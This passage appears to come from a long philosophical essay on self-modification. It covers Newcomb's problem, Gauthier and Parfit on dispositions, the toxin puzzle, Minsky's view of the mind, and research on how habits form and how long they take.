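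The standard by which Kate judges her desires, her own happiness, stays the same throughout. (If that standard were to change as well, it would be less clear which standard should judge the change.)

Kate benefits from how a desire makes her work feel, but a disposition can also be useful because of how other people react to it. In an example Parfit takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child. If he complies, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, and he is soon inviting the robber to shoot. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has little reason to do anything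 but leave. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though he will act irrationally until it wears off.

In the third case, which involves no drug, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only passing driver a large reward to take him home. He can pay only once he is home, and anyone can tell when he is lying. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Since paying will be worse for him once he is home, he knows that he will not pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him there.

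The man can't solve the problem by deciding in the desert to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. (The same obstacle arises in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where someone is offered a reward merely for intending to drink something unpleasant.) The man needs to be trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

### Newcomb's problem

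Robert Nozick published the best-known version of this predicament in 1969. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes it with an alien called Omega, an excellent predictor of human behaviour that has never been known to make a mistake. Omega sets out a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Omega then flies away.

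| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory compares acts by what they cause, and nothing it does now can affect what is in box B. Let x be the agent's probability that box B is full. Taking box B alone is worth x × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever x is, so the agent takes both.

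An evidential decision theorist treats its choice as evidence about what is in box B. If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes only box B and usually gets $1,000,000.

Causal decision theorists reply that Omega is rewarding irrationality, and that the rewards don't make the irrational choice rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that the causal theory is consistent. But an agent that follows causal decision theory and hears about Omega early enough can also consider a different decision, which is what kind of agent it should be when it is offered the boxes.

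### What a causal decision theorist would become

Suppose a program that follows causal decision theory can rewrite itself on Monday. Omega will examine it on Tuesday and fill the boxes, and the program will choose on Wednesday. Because the rewrite happens before the examination, it can affect what Omega puts in the boxes. If the program turns itself into a one-boxer, Omega will put $1,000,000 in box B. If the program stays as it is, it will get $1,000, so by its own causal standard it should change.

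Omega needs to predict only slightly better than chance for this to hold. If it is right with probability a, a one-boxer can expect a × $1,000,000, while a two-boxer can expect (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The one-boxer does better whenever a is above 0.5005.

Suppose instead that Omega examined the program on Sunday. By Monday box B is already full or already empty, and becoming a one-boxer would cost the program $1,000 in either case. Even if Omega foresaw whether the program would rewrite itself, this makes no difference to a causal decision theorist, because Monday's rewrite does not cause Sunday's forecast. In Meacham's extreme case, the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. Even if this agent can irrevocably commit to any later course of action, it will take both boxes and get only $1,000.

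The program would therefore rewrite itself to take one box when the prediction depended on its state after the rewrite, and both boxes when the prediction depended only on earlier facts. The rewritten program does not follow causal decision theory, because on Wednesday it sometimes leaves $1,000 behind even though taking the money would cause no loss. It also differs from an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which would take one box in both versions.

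Evidential decision theorists have a similar reason to change if both boxes are transparent. An agent who can already see $1,000,000 learns nothing about box B from its choice, so it takes both boxes. Omega will normally have predicted this and left box B empty. Meacham points out that an evidential decision theorist who could bind itself before looking would commit to taking only box B. According to Arbital, the stranded driver has the same problem if he values his life at $1,000,000 and the ride costs $1,000. Once he is in town, he already knows he has been rescued, just as the agent already knows that box B is full.

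An agent can want a new disposition even when nobody is trying to predict what it will do. Meacham discusses a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the next ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the one in front of her makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Someone disposed to stop after a hundred pieces would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

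Arntzenius and colleagues blame this result on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. Meacham thinks this excuses decision theory too easily. Either way, Eve's own values give her a reason to become someone who stops.

### Agents who can partly read one another

Omega reads people far better than they can read one another. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), developed a theory for agents whose dispositions others can only sometimes see. He wanted to defend morality as a rational constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests. His starting point was that when each person directly maximises her own utility, the result is often worse for everyone than an available alternative.

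Gauthier contrasted two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever it would benefit from doing so. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement, even at some loss to itself, with those it expects to keep it too. Whether constraint benefits an agent depends on how often agents correctly recognise one another's dispositions, because a constrained maximiser gains little if nobody can tell that it is constrained and loses heavily if it trusts everybody.

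Suppose two agents meet and each must cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if both defect, each gets 1/3. Half of the population is constrained and the other half is straightforward. Let p be the chance that two constrained agents who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained agent who meets a straightforward one wrongly trusts it and is exploited. In every other meeting both agents defect.

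When a constrained agent meets another, its expected payoff is 1/3 + p/3, because recognition raises its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3. When it meets a straightforward agent, it can expect 1/3 − q/3. The two kinds of meeting are equally likely, so on average a constrained agent gets

½ × (1/3 + p/3) + ½ × (1/3 − q/3) = 1/3 + (p − q)/6.

A straightforward agent gets 1/3 from its own kind. From a constrained agent it can expect 1/3 + 2q/3, because successful exploitation raises its payoff from 1/3 to 1. Its average is

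½ × 1/3 + ½ × (1/3 + 2q/3) = 1/3 + q/3.

Constraint is advantageous if (p − q)/6 is greater than q/3, which simplifies to p > 3q, so the chance of mutual recognition must be more than three times the chance of exploitation. The factor is three because a constrained agent gains 1/3 from each recognition, while in each exploitation the victim loses 1/3 and the exploiter gains 2/3.

If the chance of recognition, p, is 0.6 and the chance of exploitation, q, is 0.1, constrained agents average about 0.42 and straightforward ones about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the averages become about 0.38 and 0.43, and an agent should stay straightforward. If a share r of the population is constrained, constrained agents do better only when p/q exceeds (1 + r)/r. When only one agent in ten is constrained, recognition must therefore be more than eleven times as likely as exploitation.

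Parfit objected that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and remain self-interested. With p at 0.6 and the usual q at 0.1, someone who could fool constrained agents more than a quarter of the time would lose by becoming one. Gauthier answered that people are too "translucent" to count on fooling others, because they sometimes can't hide what they intend. He later gave up the claim that people could not deceive others, and Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier's case for real trustworthiness depends on that claim.

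### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Suppose others can recognize trustworthiness well enough that an agent makes itself trustworthy, and it can now profit by secretly breaking a promise. Gauthier held that keeping the promise is rational. In his view, rationality applies first to dispositions, and an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent to have. Parfit thought that it could be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

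In Parfit's counterexample, two people on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and enslaves the other by becoming someone who always carries out his threats. She escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening her pointless. Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she acts on her disposition, she refuses and they both die.

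At first Gauthier accepted that refusing would be rational. He later said that an agent need not stick to a disposition once the agent has reason to think that acquiring it did not make their life go better. Parfit responded by changing the story so that the woman's disposition saved her life some time ago and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has been good for her overall, so on Gauthier's revised view she should still refuse the coconut and die minutes before her rescue.

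Gauthier could revise his principle further and say that an act is rational only if the disposition behind it is in the agent's interests at the time. The woman could then rationally hand over the coconut. But the stranded driver could also rationally keep his money, since his trustworthiness helped him in the desert and only loses him money in town. Parfit argues that no version of Gauthier's principle supports keeping promises against one's own interests without also supporting the woman's deadly refusal.

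Gauthier's better argument concerned policies. In a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence, he argued that someone who accepts a policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis had said that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit sides with Lewis because he thinks such a policy needs the intention or disposition, and the acts are unwelcome side effects. Suppose the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He gains nothing by this, since the robber will leave anyway, but on Gauthier's view burning them is rational.

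The "side effect" reply is more convincing for burnt manuscripts than for promises. The stranger takes the driver home because he foresees the payment, and if he is a reliable judge, the driver can't have the helpful disposition without paying. Defenders of functional decision theory, a rival to the causal theory, take a position close to Gauthier's. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, and drivers who pay do better than drivers who don't. Parfit can agree that the driver should be someone who will pay. He denies only that paying is rational in itself, because by then the driver is safe and gets nothing for his money. On this view the payment, like Kate's collapses, is a bad effect of a good disposition.

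Gauthier also argued that people who start from the Self-interest Theory would do better to believe his theory instead, so the Self-interest Theory itself supports the change. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the reply that this benefit does not show Gauthier's theory to be true, because the two theories contradict each other. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, its support gives no reason to accept his.

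Parfit seems to be right that an act does not become rational just because it comes from a useful disposition. But he and Gauthier agree about which dispositions to acquire, so their dispute matters to an agent planning a change mostly because of what may happen afterwards. Once the driver reaches town, he would gain by losing his trustworthiness just long enough to keep the money. If he could do this at will, a perceptive stranger would foresee it and leave him in the desert. The change will help him only if it is hard to undo or he will not want to undo it. A driver who agrees with Gauthier has an advantage here because he believes that paying is rational. Parfit allows that without such a belief people may find a disposition harder to acquire, and may have to resort to drugs or hypnosis.

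### Seeing the reason to change

With a mistaken self-model, the stranded driver could fail to see his reason to change, as Sally could have before her game show. Suppose he wrongly believes that he would pay. If the stranger can detect only lies, the driver passes the test, gets home and then finds that he would rather keep the money, so his mistake has benefited him. If the stranger is a good judge of what people will do, the driver stays in the desert and does not know why. Parfit rules out such mistakes by assuming that the driver would believe he was going to pay only if it was true.

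An agent deciding whether to become a constrained maximiser must also know how it looks to others. The values of p and q depend partly on its face, voice and reputation, which other people may be better placed to judge. If Ruth promises to meet a friend, the friend may know better than Ruth how much the promise is worth. Ruth could overrate her credibility and so see no need to become more reliable.

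Kate needs to know what else would change if her ambition weakened. She stays as she is because she believes a weaker desire would make writing boring. If she is wrong, she is putting up with the collapses for nothing. Parfit counts only motives that are causally possible for a person, given human nature and her own nature, and concedes that it would often be hard to know which motives are possible.

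Finally, an agent has to judge whether it will keep to the plan it prefers. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would drink if she went. Her best plan would be to go and not drink, but since she doesn't expect to keep to it, she should stay at home. If she overrated her resolve, she would go. When Meacham asks whether decision theories recommend themselves, he therefore considers only agents who are almost certain that they will follow the theory. The alcoholic can't assume this about herself, but her doubts about her resolve give her a reason to want a different disposition.

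## Why change oneself through habits rather than by command?

Meacham's alcoholic would like to be someone who can sit in a bar without drinking, and the most direct way to become that person would be to order herself to. People often give themselves such orders, with little success. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) cites figures showing that about 70 per cent of smokers want to quit and fewer than one in ten manage it each year. Smoking is a hard case because nicotine is addictive. Ruth has no addiction to overcome, but if she orders herself on New Year's Eve to be a runner, by January she may have changed only what she says about herself.

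### An intention that a million dollars can't buy

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire with a vial of toxin that makes anyone who drinks it painfully ill for a day but has no lasting effects. Suppose he offers to pay Ruth a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether she has the intention. She will be paid before the afternoon, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

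Ruth's first idea is to form the intention to drink, collect the money and leave the vial alone. But if she plans at midnight to leave the vial alone, she does not intend to drink. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend to drink. Fear doesn't stop her, since she would happily put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. She struggles to form the intention because by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink the toxin, signing away her savings on the same condition, or paying a hypnotist to plant the intention. As midnight approaches, she can only grit her teeth and mutter that she will drink the toxin.

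If an intention were an order one gives oneself, Ruth could simply give the order at midnight. Kavka concludes that intentions are instead dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act. The million she is offered gives her a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. Kavka traces her difficulty to this missing reason rather than to her expectation that she won't drink, which itself results from having no reason to. He compares intention to belief, which is limited by evidence in the same way, however useful the belief would be.

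Someone who shared Gauthier's view of policies might do better. If she thought that adopting a profitable plan made it rational to carry the plan out, she would have a reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon, and so she could intend at midnight to drink it. She would win the million dollars and be ill for a day. But she would need to hold this view already, since she couldn't adopt it at half past eleven just to win the money.

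Unlike drinking the toxin, running tomorrow will do Ruth good, so she has a reason to run and can sincerely intend to. But she can't make that intention firmer simply because a firmer one would be useful. Even a sincere intention leaves her old disposition in place, so at six in the morning she will have both the intention to run and the tendency to stay in bed.

### States that trying prevents

Other states are out of reach because trying to produce them prevents them. Elster's *States that are Essentially by-products* describes mental and social states that come about only as side effects of acts done for other ends. The chapter of the same title in *Sour Grapes* gives spontaneity as an example. A guest who keeps checking whether he is being spontaneous is not acting spontaneously. Some of these states are desirable, so people keep trying to bring them about, and Elster calls such attempts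 "excess of will".

An automatic morning run is only partly like this. Ruth can openly aim at the habit over several months without undermining it, but on a particular morning she can intend only the run. If she stops at the door to ask whether running has become automatic, she is deliberating about it, so it isn't automatic at that moment.

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal gave the classic advice for someone in this position. In the *Pensées* he argues that a person should bet on God's existence, since the possible gain is infinite and the stake is small. His imagined listener accepts the argument but complains that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to work on his passions rather than look for more proofs, and to begin as other converts did, by acting as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal thinks that belief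 will follow naturally and that the man's critical sharpness will dull.

The advice avoids the obstacle that defeats Ruth at midnight. The man can't believe for the sake of the reward, but he can go to mass because going may lead him to believe. He has a reason for each step, so he can intend each step. But his belief will then rest on routine rather than evidence. If he remembers how he acquired it, he will have grounds to distrust it, and if he forgets, he will have lost some self-knowledge. (He may also acquire new values along with his faith, a problem Agnes Callard discusses in her work on self-creation.) Ruth can use the same method with fewer drawbacks, because a habit of running is neither true nor false and she loses nothing by remembering how she built it.

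### Why the mind has no master switch

None of this explains why Ruth can't switch off her sleepiness at six. She has a good reason to be awake, and trying to stay awake, unlike trying to fall asleep, doesn't defeat itself. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, offers an explanation in his draft chapter *From Pain to Suffering* (2005).

Minsky describes starting to fall asleep while working on a technical theory. He found himself imagining that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to develop the same technique. A flicker of anger woke him up, and he went on working. In fact, Challenger worked in a completely different field. He was a close friend with whom Minsky had recently argued, which made him a convenient person to be angry with.

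Minsky treats the mind as a collection of parts, each connected to only a few of the others. In his account, the part occupied with work can't directly stop the part that brings on sleep. Instead, it has learned to call up a fantasy that arouses anger, which interferes with sleep. Minsky says evolution didn't provide a simpler connection because "Directness would be too dangerous". A person who could turn off hunger to keep working might starve, and one who could turn off sleep would wear out her body. Few animals with such powers would have lived to leave descendants. In a later chapter, *The Self*, he generalizes that if any one part of a mind could take control of all the rest, the whole would soon be dead.

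Indirect methods are hard to apply in the right amount. With too little anger, Minsky would have dozed off again, and with too much he would have forgotten what he was working on. He describes a dieter, Celia, who resists a chocolate cake by picturing a friend who looks splendid in a new bathing suit. If the picture makes her jealous enough to be depressed, she may eat the whole cake. *Self-Control*, a section of his earlier book *The Society of Mind*, lists other methods, such as coffee, exercise, a set jaw, or the thought of a loved one's disapproval. It also includes plain orders to oneself, such as "Keep on trying", which Minsky writes can work at first but always fail in the end.

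His evolutionary argument is a conjecture, and he doesn't support it with evidence about how brains evolved. It is most convincing for hunger, pain and sleep, where an override could kill, and less convincing for Ruth's tendency to look at her phone before she gets up, since she would come to no harm if she could end that habit by command. Perhaps no direct connection exists there because nothing ever favoured one.

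The argument is stronger given the limits of self-knowledge. An agent that overrides part of itself may not know what harm that part helped prevent. Ruth may mistake lack of sleep or the start of a fever for laziness at six, and with a switch she would run anyway. Without one, she has to deal with her tiredness first, and may discover its cause as she does.

In *The Conservative Self*, Minsky gives another reason for changing slowly. A person who starts a plan also has to stop herself from cancelling it later. If people could change what they wanted at will, they could never depend on themselves. The stranded driver needed a change that he couldn't undo in town, and Ruth is in a similar position. If she could make herself a keen runner by decree in January, she could undo the change the same way during a bad week in February.

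### Living up to a simple description

People also become easier to manage by becoming simpler. In *Self-Models and Self-Consistency*, Minsky writes that a plan with many steps is useless to someone who tends to quit halfway, so a planner needs some idea of what she will actually do. Nobody can predict a whole brain in detail, but people describe themselves and one another in phrases as short as "Joan is tidy", and use these to discard plans they wouldn't carry out. When a prediction proves right, they feel gratified, which trains them to behave more as the description says. Over time, according to *Traits*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, imagined traits can become real.

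A person can therefore close a gap between her self-model and herself by changing either one. If Ruth thinks of herself as a runner and isn't one, she can correct the belief or she can run. Thinking of herself as a runner may also spare her some deliberation, since on a wet morning it is easier to say what a runner would do than whether she feels like running.

The same process could work just as well on a bad description. Someone who calls herself lazy is also making a forecast, and every morning she stays in bed confirms it. Vague descriptions are a problem because nothing disconfirms them. Minsky quotes a character sketch that tells its reader she is sociable at times and reserved at others, and sometimes doubts her decisions. Almost everybody recognises herself in it, though it can't predict what she will do on any given morning. "I run at six on weekdays" is a better self-image to live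 up to because a single morning can show that it is false.

Minsky cites no experiment for this process. The Greenpeace study that Webber discussed supports half of it, since people with weak attitudes tended to describe themselves in line with what they had just done. The study didn't test whether the new description then guides later acts. Minsky also thinks simplification can go too far. He considers it rash to commit to a long-range plan with no way of backing out, and especially dangerous to change oneself in a way that prevents further change.

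### How repetition builds a habit

Psychologists usually explain habits in terms of a cue, a response and a reward. For Ruth, the cue is the alarm and the sight of her shoes by the door, the response is the run, and the reward is how she feels afterwards. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* describes two old principles of learning that apply here. The first is the law of effect: an animal or person repeats an act more often if it has turned out well and less often if it has turned out badly. The second is the law of exercise: the link between a cue and a response grows stronger the more often the response follows the cue.

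A standard formula from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, makes the law of effect precise. Let Q be the value that Ruth's brain has stored for running when the alarm rings, and let r be the reward from the latest run. After each run, Q changes as follows:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the surprise, or how much better the run was than the stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the surprise is added to Q. Suppose α is 0.2, Q starts at 0, a run in decent weather is worth 10, and the stored value of staying in bed is always 3. The fourth run is in sleet and is worth −5.

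| Run | Q before | Reward r | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 10 | 3.6 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 4.88 |
| 4 | 4.88 | −5 | 4.88 − 0.2 × 9.88 ≈ 2.90 |

After one run, bed still has the higher stored value, so Ruth must get herself out for the second run by some other means. After two runs, running has the higher stored value. Then one miserable morning brings Q back below 3, and she has to start pushing herself again.

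In this formula, r is what Ruth experiences on the day. Her better health in a year counts only if she feels some of the benefit that morning. If most of her first runs are unpleasant, she will be training herself to stay in bed, however good her reasons for running are. A hot shower or a friend's company straight after the run may therefore strengthen the habit more than a correct belief that running is good for her heart.

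*Gamification of Behavior Change* treats learning by repetition alone as a separate mechanism that complements learning from rewards. A simple version replaces the reward with the number 1, so that the strength H of the link between alarm and run changes by H ← H + α(1 − H) each time Ruth runs. With α at 0.2, her first three runs raise H from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, and the run in the sleet raises it to about 0.59. On this rule, a horrible run counts as much as a pleasant one. Ruth doesn't know which rule describes her better, and they have different implications for whether she should go out in bad weather.

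An economic experiment suggests that a past choice doesn't always influence the next one by itself. In *Habits as Adaptations*, Matysková, Rogers and colleagues (2019) showed 76 people images of a hundred red and blue dots and paid them for identifying the more common colour. The split was always 51 to 49, so this took some effort. The images came in pairs, and in some rounds the second was likely to have the same majority colour as the first. In those rounds, people tended to repeat their first choice if they weren't told the correct answer before seeing the second image. If they were told, they leaned towards the revealed colour, and their own first choice had no further influence. When the two images were unrelated, neither the first choice nor the revealed colour affected the second choice.

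Matysková and colleagues infer that people rely on past actions when those actions carry useful information, rather than from a fixed taste for repetition. But their "habit" is an influence from one picture to the next, and it may have little in common with a habit that takes Ruth three months to build. Their result is better evidence against certain economic models in which people simply value consistency with their past consumption than against the law of exercise.

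### When a habit outlives its goal

From the outside, a habit looks like a deliberate act. To tell them apart, psychologists use the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. They then put the rat back with the lever and count how often it presses. No pellets arrive during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

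If the rat presses because it expects a pellet and wants one, it should now press less. Moderately trained rats do press less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Experimenters conclude that, after extensive training, the lever and its surroundings trigger the response directly. The formula above gives a similar result because Q records how well pressing has turned out in the past, but not why. Making the rat stop wanting pellets doesn't change Q until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

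Researchers have found it hard to show in people that longer training makes an action persist after its reward is no longer wanted. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce this effect.

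In the first of these, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to the wrists by pressing foot pedals. A square on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, which the student could prevent by pressing the pedal on the same side in time. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist in front of the student and went on showing the squares. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist. The second experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise, the third used rewards, and the last two repeated the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues. Longer training didn't produce stronger habits in any of the five. Small samples are an unlikely explanation, because 16 people would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting the original effect if it was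 as large as it seemed, and de Wit and colleagues planned for at least 24 in each group.

These failures suggest that an hour or a few days of laboratory practice isn't enough to overcome a person's knowledge of what she is doing. They don't show that people lack habits. The test also doesn't distinguish strong habits from weak deliberate control, since either can make someone fail it. De Wit and colleagues think weak control may explain why people with compulsive disorders often do badly on it.

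Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, ran the test outside the laboratory. They gave people a phone game in which players could land a spaceship at any hour of the day and dig for gold worth real money. Each visit took about ten seconds and cost a little gold. Some players were told on the third day, and others on the tenth, that the warehouse was full, so any more gold that day would be worthless. In Gera and colleagues' statistical model, visits then fell to about 12 per cent of the previous day's level after short training, but only to about 23 and 28 per cent in two groups with longer training.

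This is the effect de Wit and colleagues had looked for, although it didn't appear on every measure in the study. When Gera and colleagues scored how well each player had adapted, the short and long groups had almost the same average. The long-trained players seemed to fall into two subgroups, one that had formed a habit and one that hadn't. Players who relied more on Q-type learning in a separate task were also more goal-directed in the game, the opposite of what one would expect if that learning produced the habit. The formula is useful for illustrating how past rewards can keep their influence after the reasons for them are gone, but it may not describe how human habits form.

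*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a newer task that produced inflexible responses within about an hour. The task's designers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and 30 per cent in another, and they have not yet checked whether performance on the task is related to habits in daily life.

Ruth wants a habit that will persist even without the goal behind it, but that persistence is also the main danger. The habit will get her out of the door on a dark morning when she has lost sight of why she wanted to be fit, but it may also do so when she has an injured knee.

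### How long a habit takes

Outside the laboratory, researchers have followed habits for longer but measured them less directly. Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010), in *How Are Habits Formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do once a day after the same cue, such as breakfast. For 84 days the volunteers recorded whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt. The ratings typically rose quickly, then levelled off. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted such a curve well, the median time to reach 95 per cent of the final level was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254 days. Missing a single day made little difference.

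The popular figure of 66 days is less solid than it sounds. It leaves out more than half of the volunteers, whose data didn't fit the curve well enough. The estimate of 254 days comes from extending a curve far past the end of the study. The volunteers also rated their own automaticity, which people may not judge accurately.

The size of the task also matters. *Time to Form a Habit*, a review of research on health habits, cites two studies, one of them Lally's, in which drinking water became a stronger habit than exercise. People also formed stronger habits when they chose the behaviour themselves, and in one study stretching became more habitual in the morning than in the evening. *Putting habit into practice, and practice into habit* evaluates a dietary programme in which habits grew fastest in the first two weeks, but the programme promoted simple behaviours. Ruth's plan to run at six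 is her own choice and has the right hour, but running is a much bigger task to automate than drinking a glass of water.

Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023), in *What Can Machine Learning Teach Us about Habit Formation?*, studied more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of handwashing by hospital staff, rather than self-reports. For each person, they used machine learning to find which features of the situation best predicted the behaviour, and they counted a habit as formed when the person's behaviour stopped becoming more predictable. This typically took months for the gym and weeks for handwashing. One reason may be that hospital staff get far more chances to wash their hands in a day than most people get to exercise in a week.

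Predictable behaviour is not necessarily automatic. A woman who goes to the gym every Tuesday because her class meets then may deliberate every time. But Buyalskaya and colleagues also found that the more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme meant to increase attendance. This resembles the rats' indifference to a change in the pellets, and it is some evidence that the gymgoers' predictability reflected real habits.

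### Paying for the early runs, and planning them

If the first few weeks are the hardest, an obvious remedy is to help people through them and rely on habit afterwards. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week digital programmes to encourage exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Forty-five per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The best one offered a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

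After the four weeks ended, only 8 per cent of the programmes, or about four, still had a measurable effect. Some of the others may have had lasting effects too small to detect, but the result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to form a habit with a month of incentives. It is less surprising given Buyalskaya's estimate, since four weeks is well short of the months that gym habits seem to need. Independent judges couldn't predict which programmes would work best, so Ruth has reason to be cautious about her own favourite method.

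An easier method is the implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Instead of resolving to run more, Ruth resolves that if the alarm rings at six, she will put her feet on the floor and reach for her shoes. This is about as close as people come to a command that works. It leaves her wishes as they are and links one act to one cue in advance, much as a habit does after many repetitions. In *The When and How of Planning*, Paschal Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Peter Gollwitzer (2024) combined 642 tests of such plans. They found average benefits of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome, which is small to medium by the usual conventions. The plans worked better when they had a strict if-then form and when people were strongly motivated and rehearsed them.

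Such plans seem to be better at starting a new response than at stopping an old one. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes a study in which Webb and colleagues trained people for five days to respond to a target on a screen. An if-then plan disrupted the new response, but similar plans didn't break the habit of smoking. Ruth also has an old habit to overcome, since she has been turning over in bed for years. She may have more success if she moves the alarm across the room, because that removes the usual cue for turning over.

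### Every act also changes the person who acts

So far, Ruth's self-modification has been deliberate. *Magic Brain Juice* (alkjash, 2018), a short blog post, argues that every action also unintentionally modifies the person who does it, because whatever a person does becomes a little easier to do again. If Ruth spends a morning in bed, for example, staying in bed becomes a little easier the next time. The post was a response to another blogger, SquirrelInHell, whom alkjash took to believe that only one process in the mind, the self, has the power to change the rest. If alkjash is right, no single process can have that power exclusively.

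A checkers program written in the 1950s by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, illustrates the claim. The program learned to play well enough to beat several excellent players. Minsky recounts that it improved when it played stronger opponents and got worse against weaker ones. Samuel eventually turned its learning off during ordinary games and let it learn only from records of master play. Ruth can't turn her learning off, so a lazy week will also shape her habits.

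To help people get started, alkjash proposes a thought experiment, the "Ten Percent Shift", in which each visit to the gym makes the next one 10 per cent easier. The first visit takes 100 units of willpower, the second 90, the third 80, and so on. The post puts the total for the first ten days at 500 units, after which the habit takes no willpower. A person deciding whether to go today should therefore imagine getting a year of results for five times today's effort.

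The sum is slightly wrong. If the effort falls by 10 units a day, the first ten days cost

100 + 90 + 80 + … + 10 = 550,

and the eleventh visit is free. But "10 per cent easier" would normally mean that each visit costs nine-tenths of the one before, so that the third costs 81 and not 80. Then the first ten days cost

100 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 651,

and the eleventh visit still costs about 35. The habit is never quite free, although the total approaches 1,000 units and never exceeds it. On this version, Ruth should imagine paying ten times today's effort for the year.

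These corrections matter less than alkjash's passing assumption that the effort will realistically fall to some positive level and stay there. Suppose it falls towards 20 units, with the part above 20 shrinking by a tenth each day. The first ten days then take about 721 units. A year of daily visits takes about 365 × 20 + 800 = 8,100 units, or 81 times the effort of the first day, and nine-tenths of that comes from the permanent 20 units a day. So the year's total effort depends mostly on how hard running will still be once it is a habit, which Ruth can't observe in January.

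Readers of the post raised further doubts. One pointed out that skipping the gym must also get easier each time, so a beginner who goes irregularly is training two habits at once. Another said he managed the first visits but gave up around the tenth, when the effort should have been lowest. A third had done long yoga-style exercises every other day for about seven years and then dropped them without difficulty. alkjash gives no evidence for the 10 per cent figure and invites readers to substitute their own curve. Lally's results fit the general idea that early repetitions strengthen a habit most, but her volunteers reached their plateaus at such different times that no single curve would fit them all.

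SquirrelInHell replied that one can take these side effects into account. A person can ask how she will develop if her whole brain carries on as it tends to, including the small changes her actions will cause, and whether she endorses the result. For Ruth, this would mean judging tomorrow's run partly as exercise and partly by how it will change the person who hears the alarm in March. Her answer will be only as reliable as her understanding of how she changes.

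## Can an agent plan well with a mistaken picture of itself?

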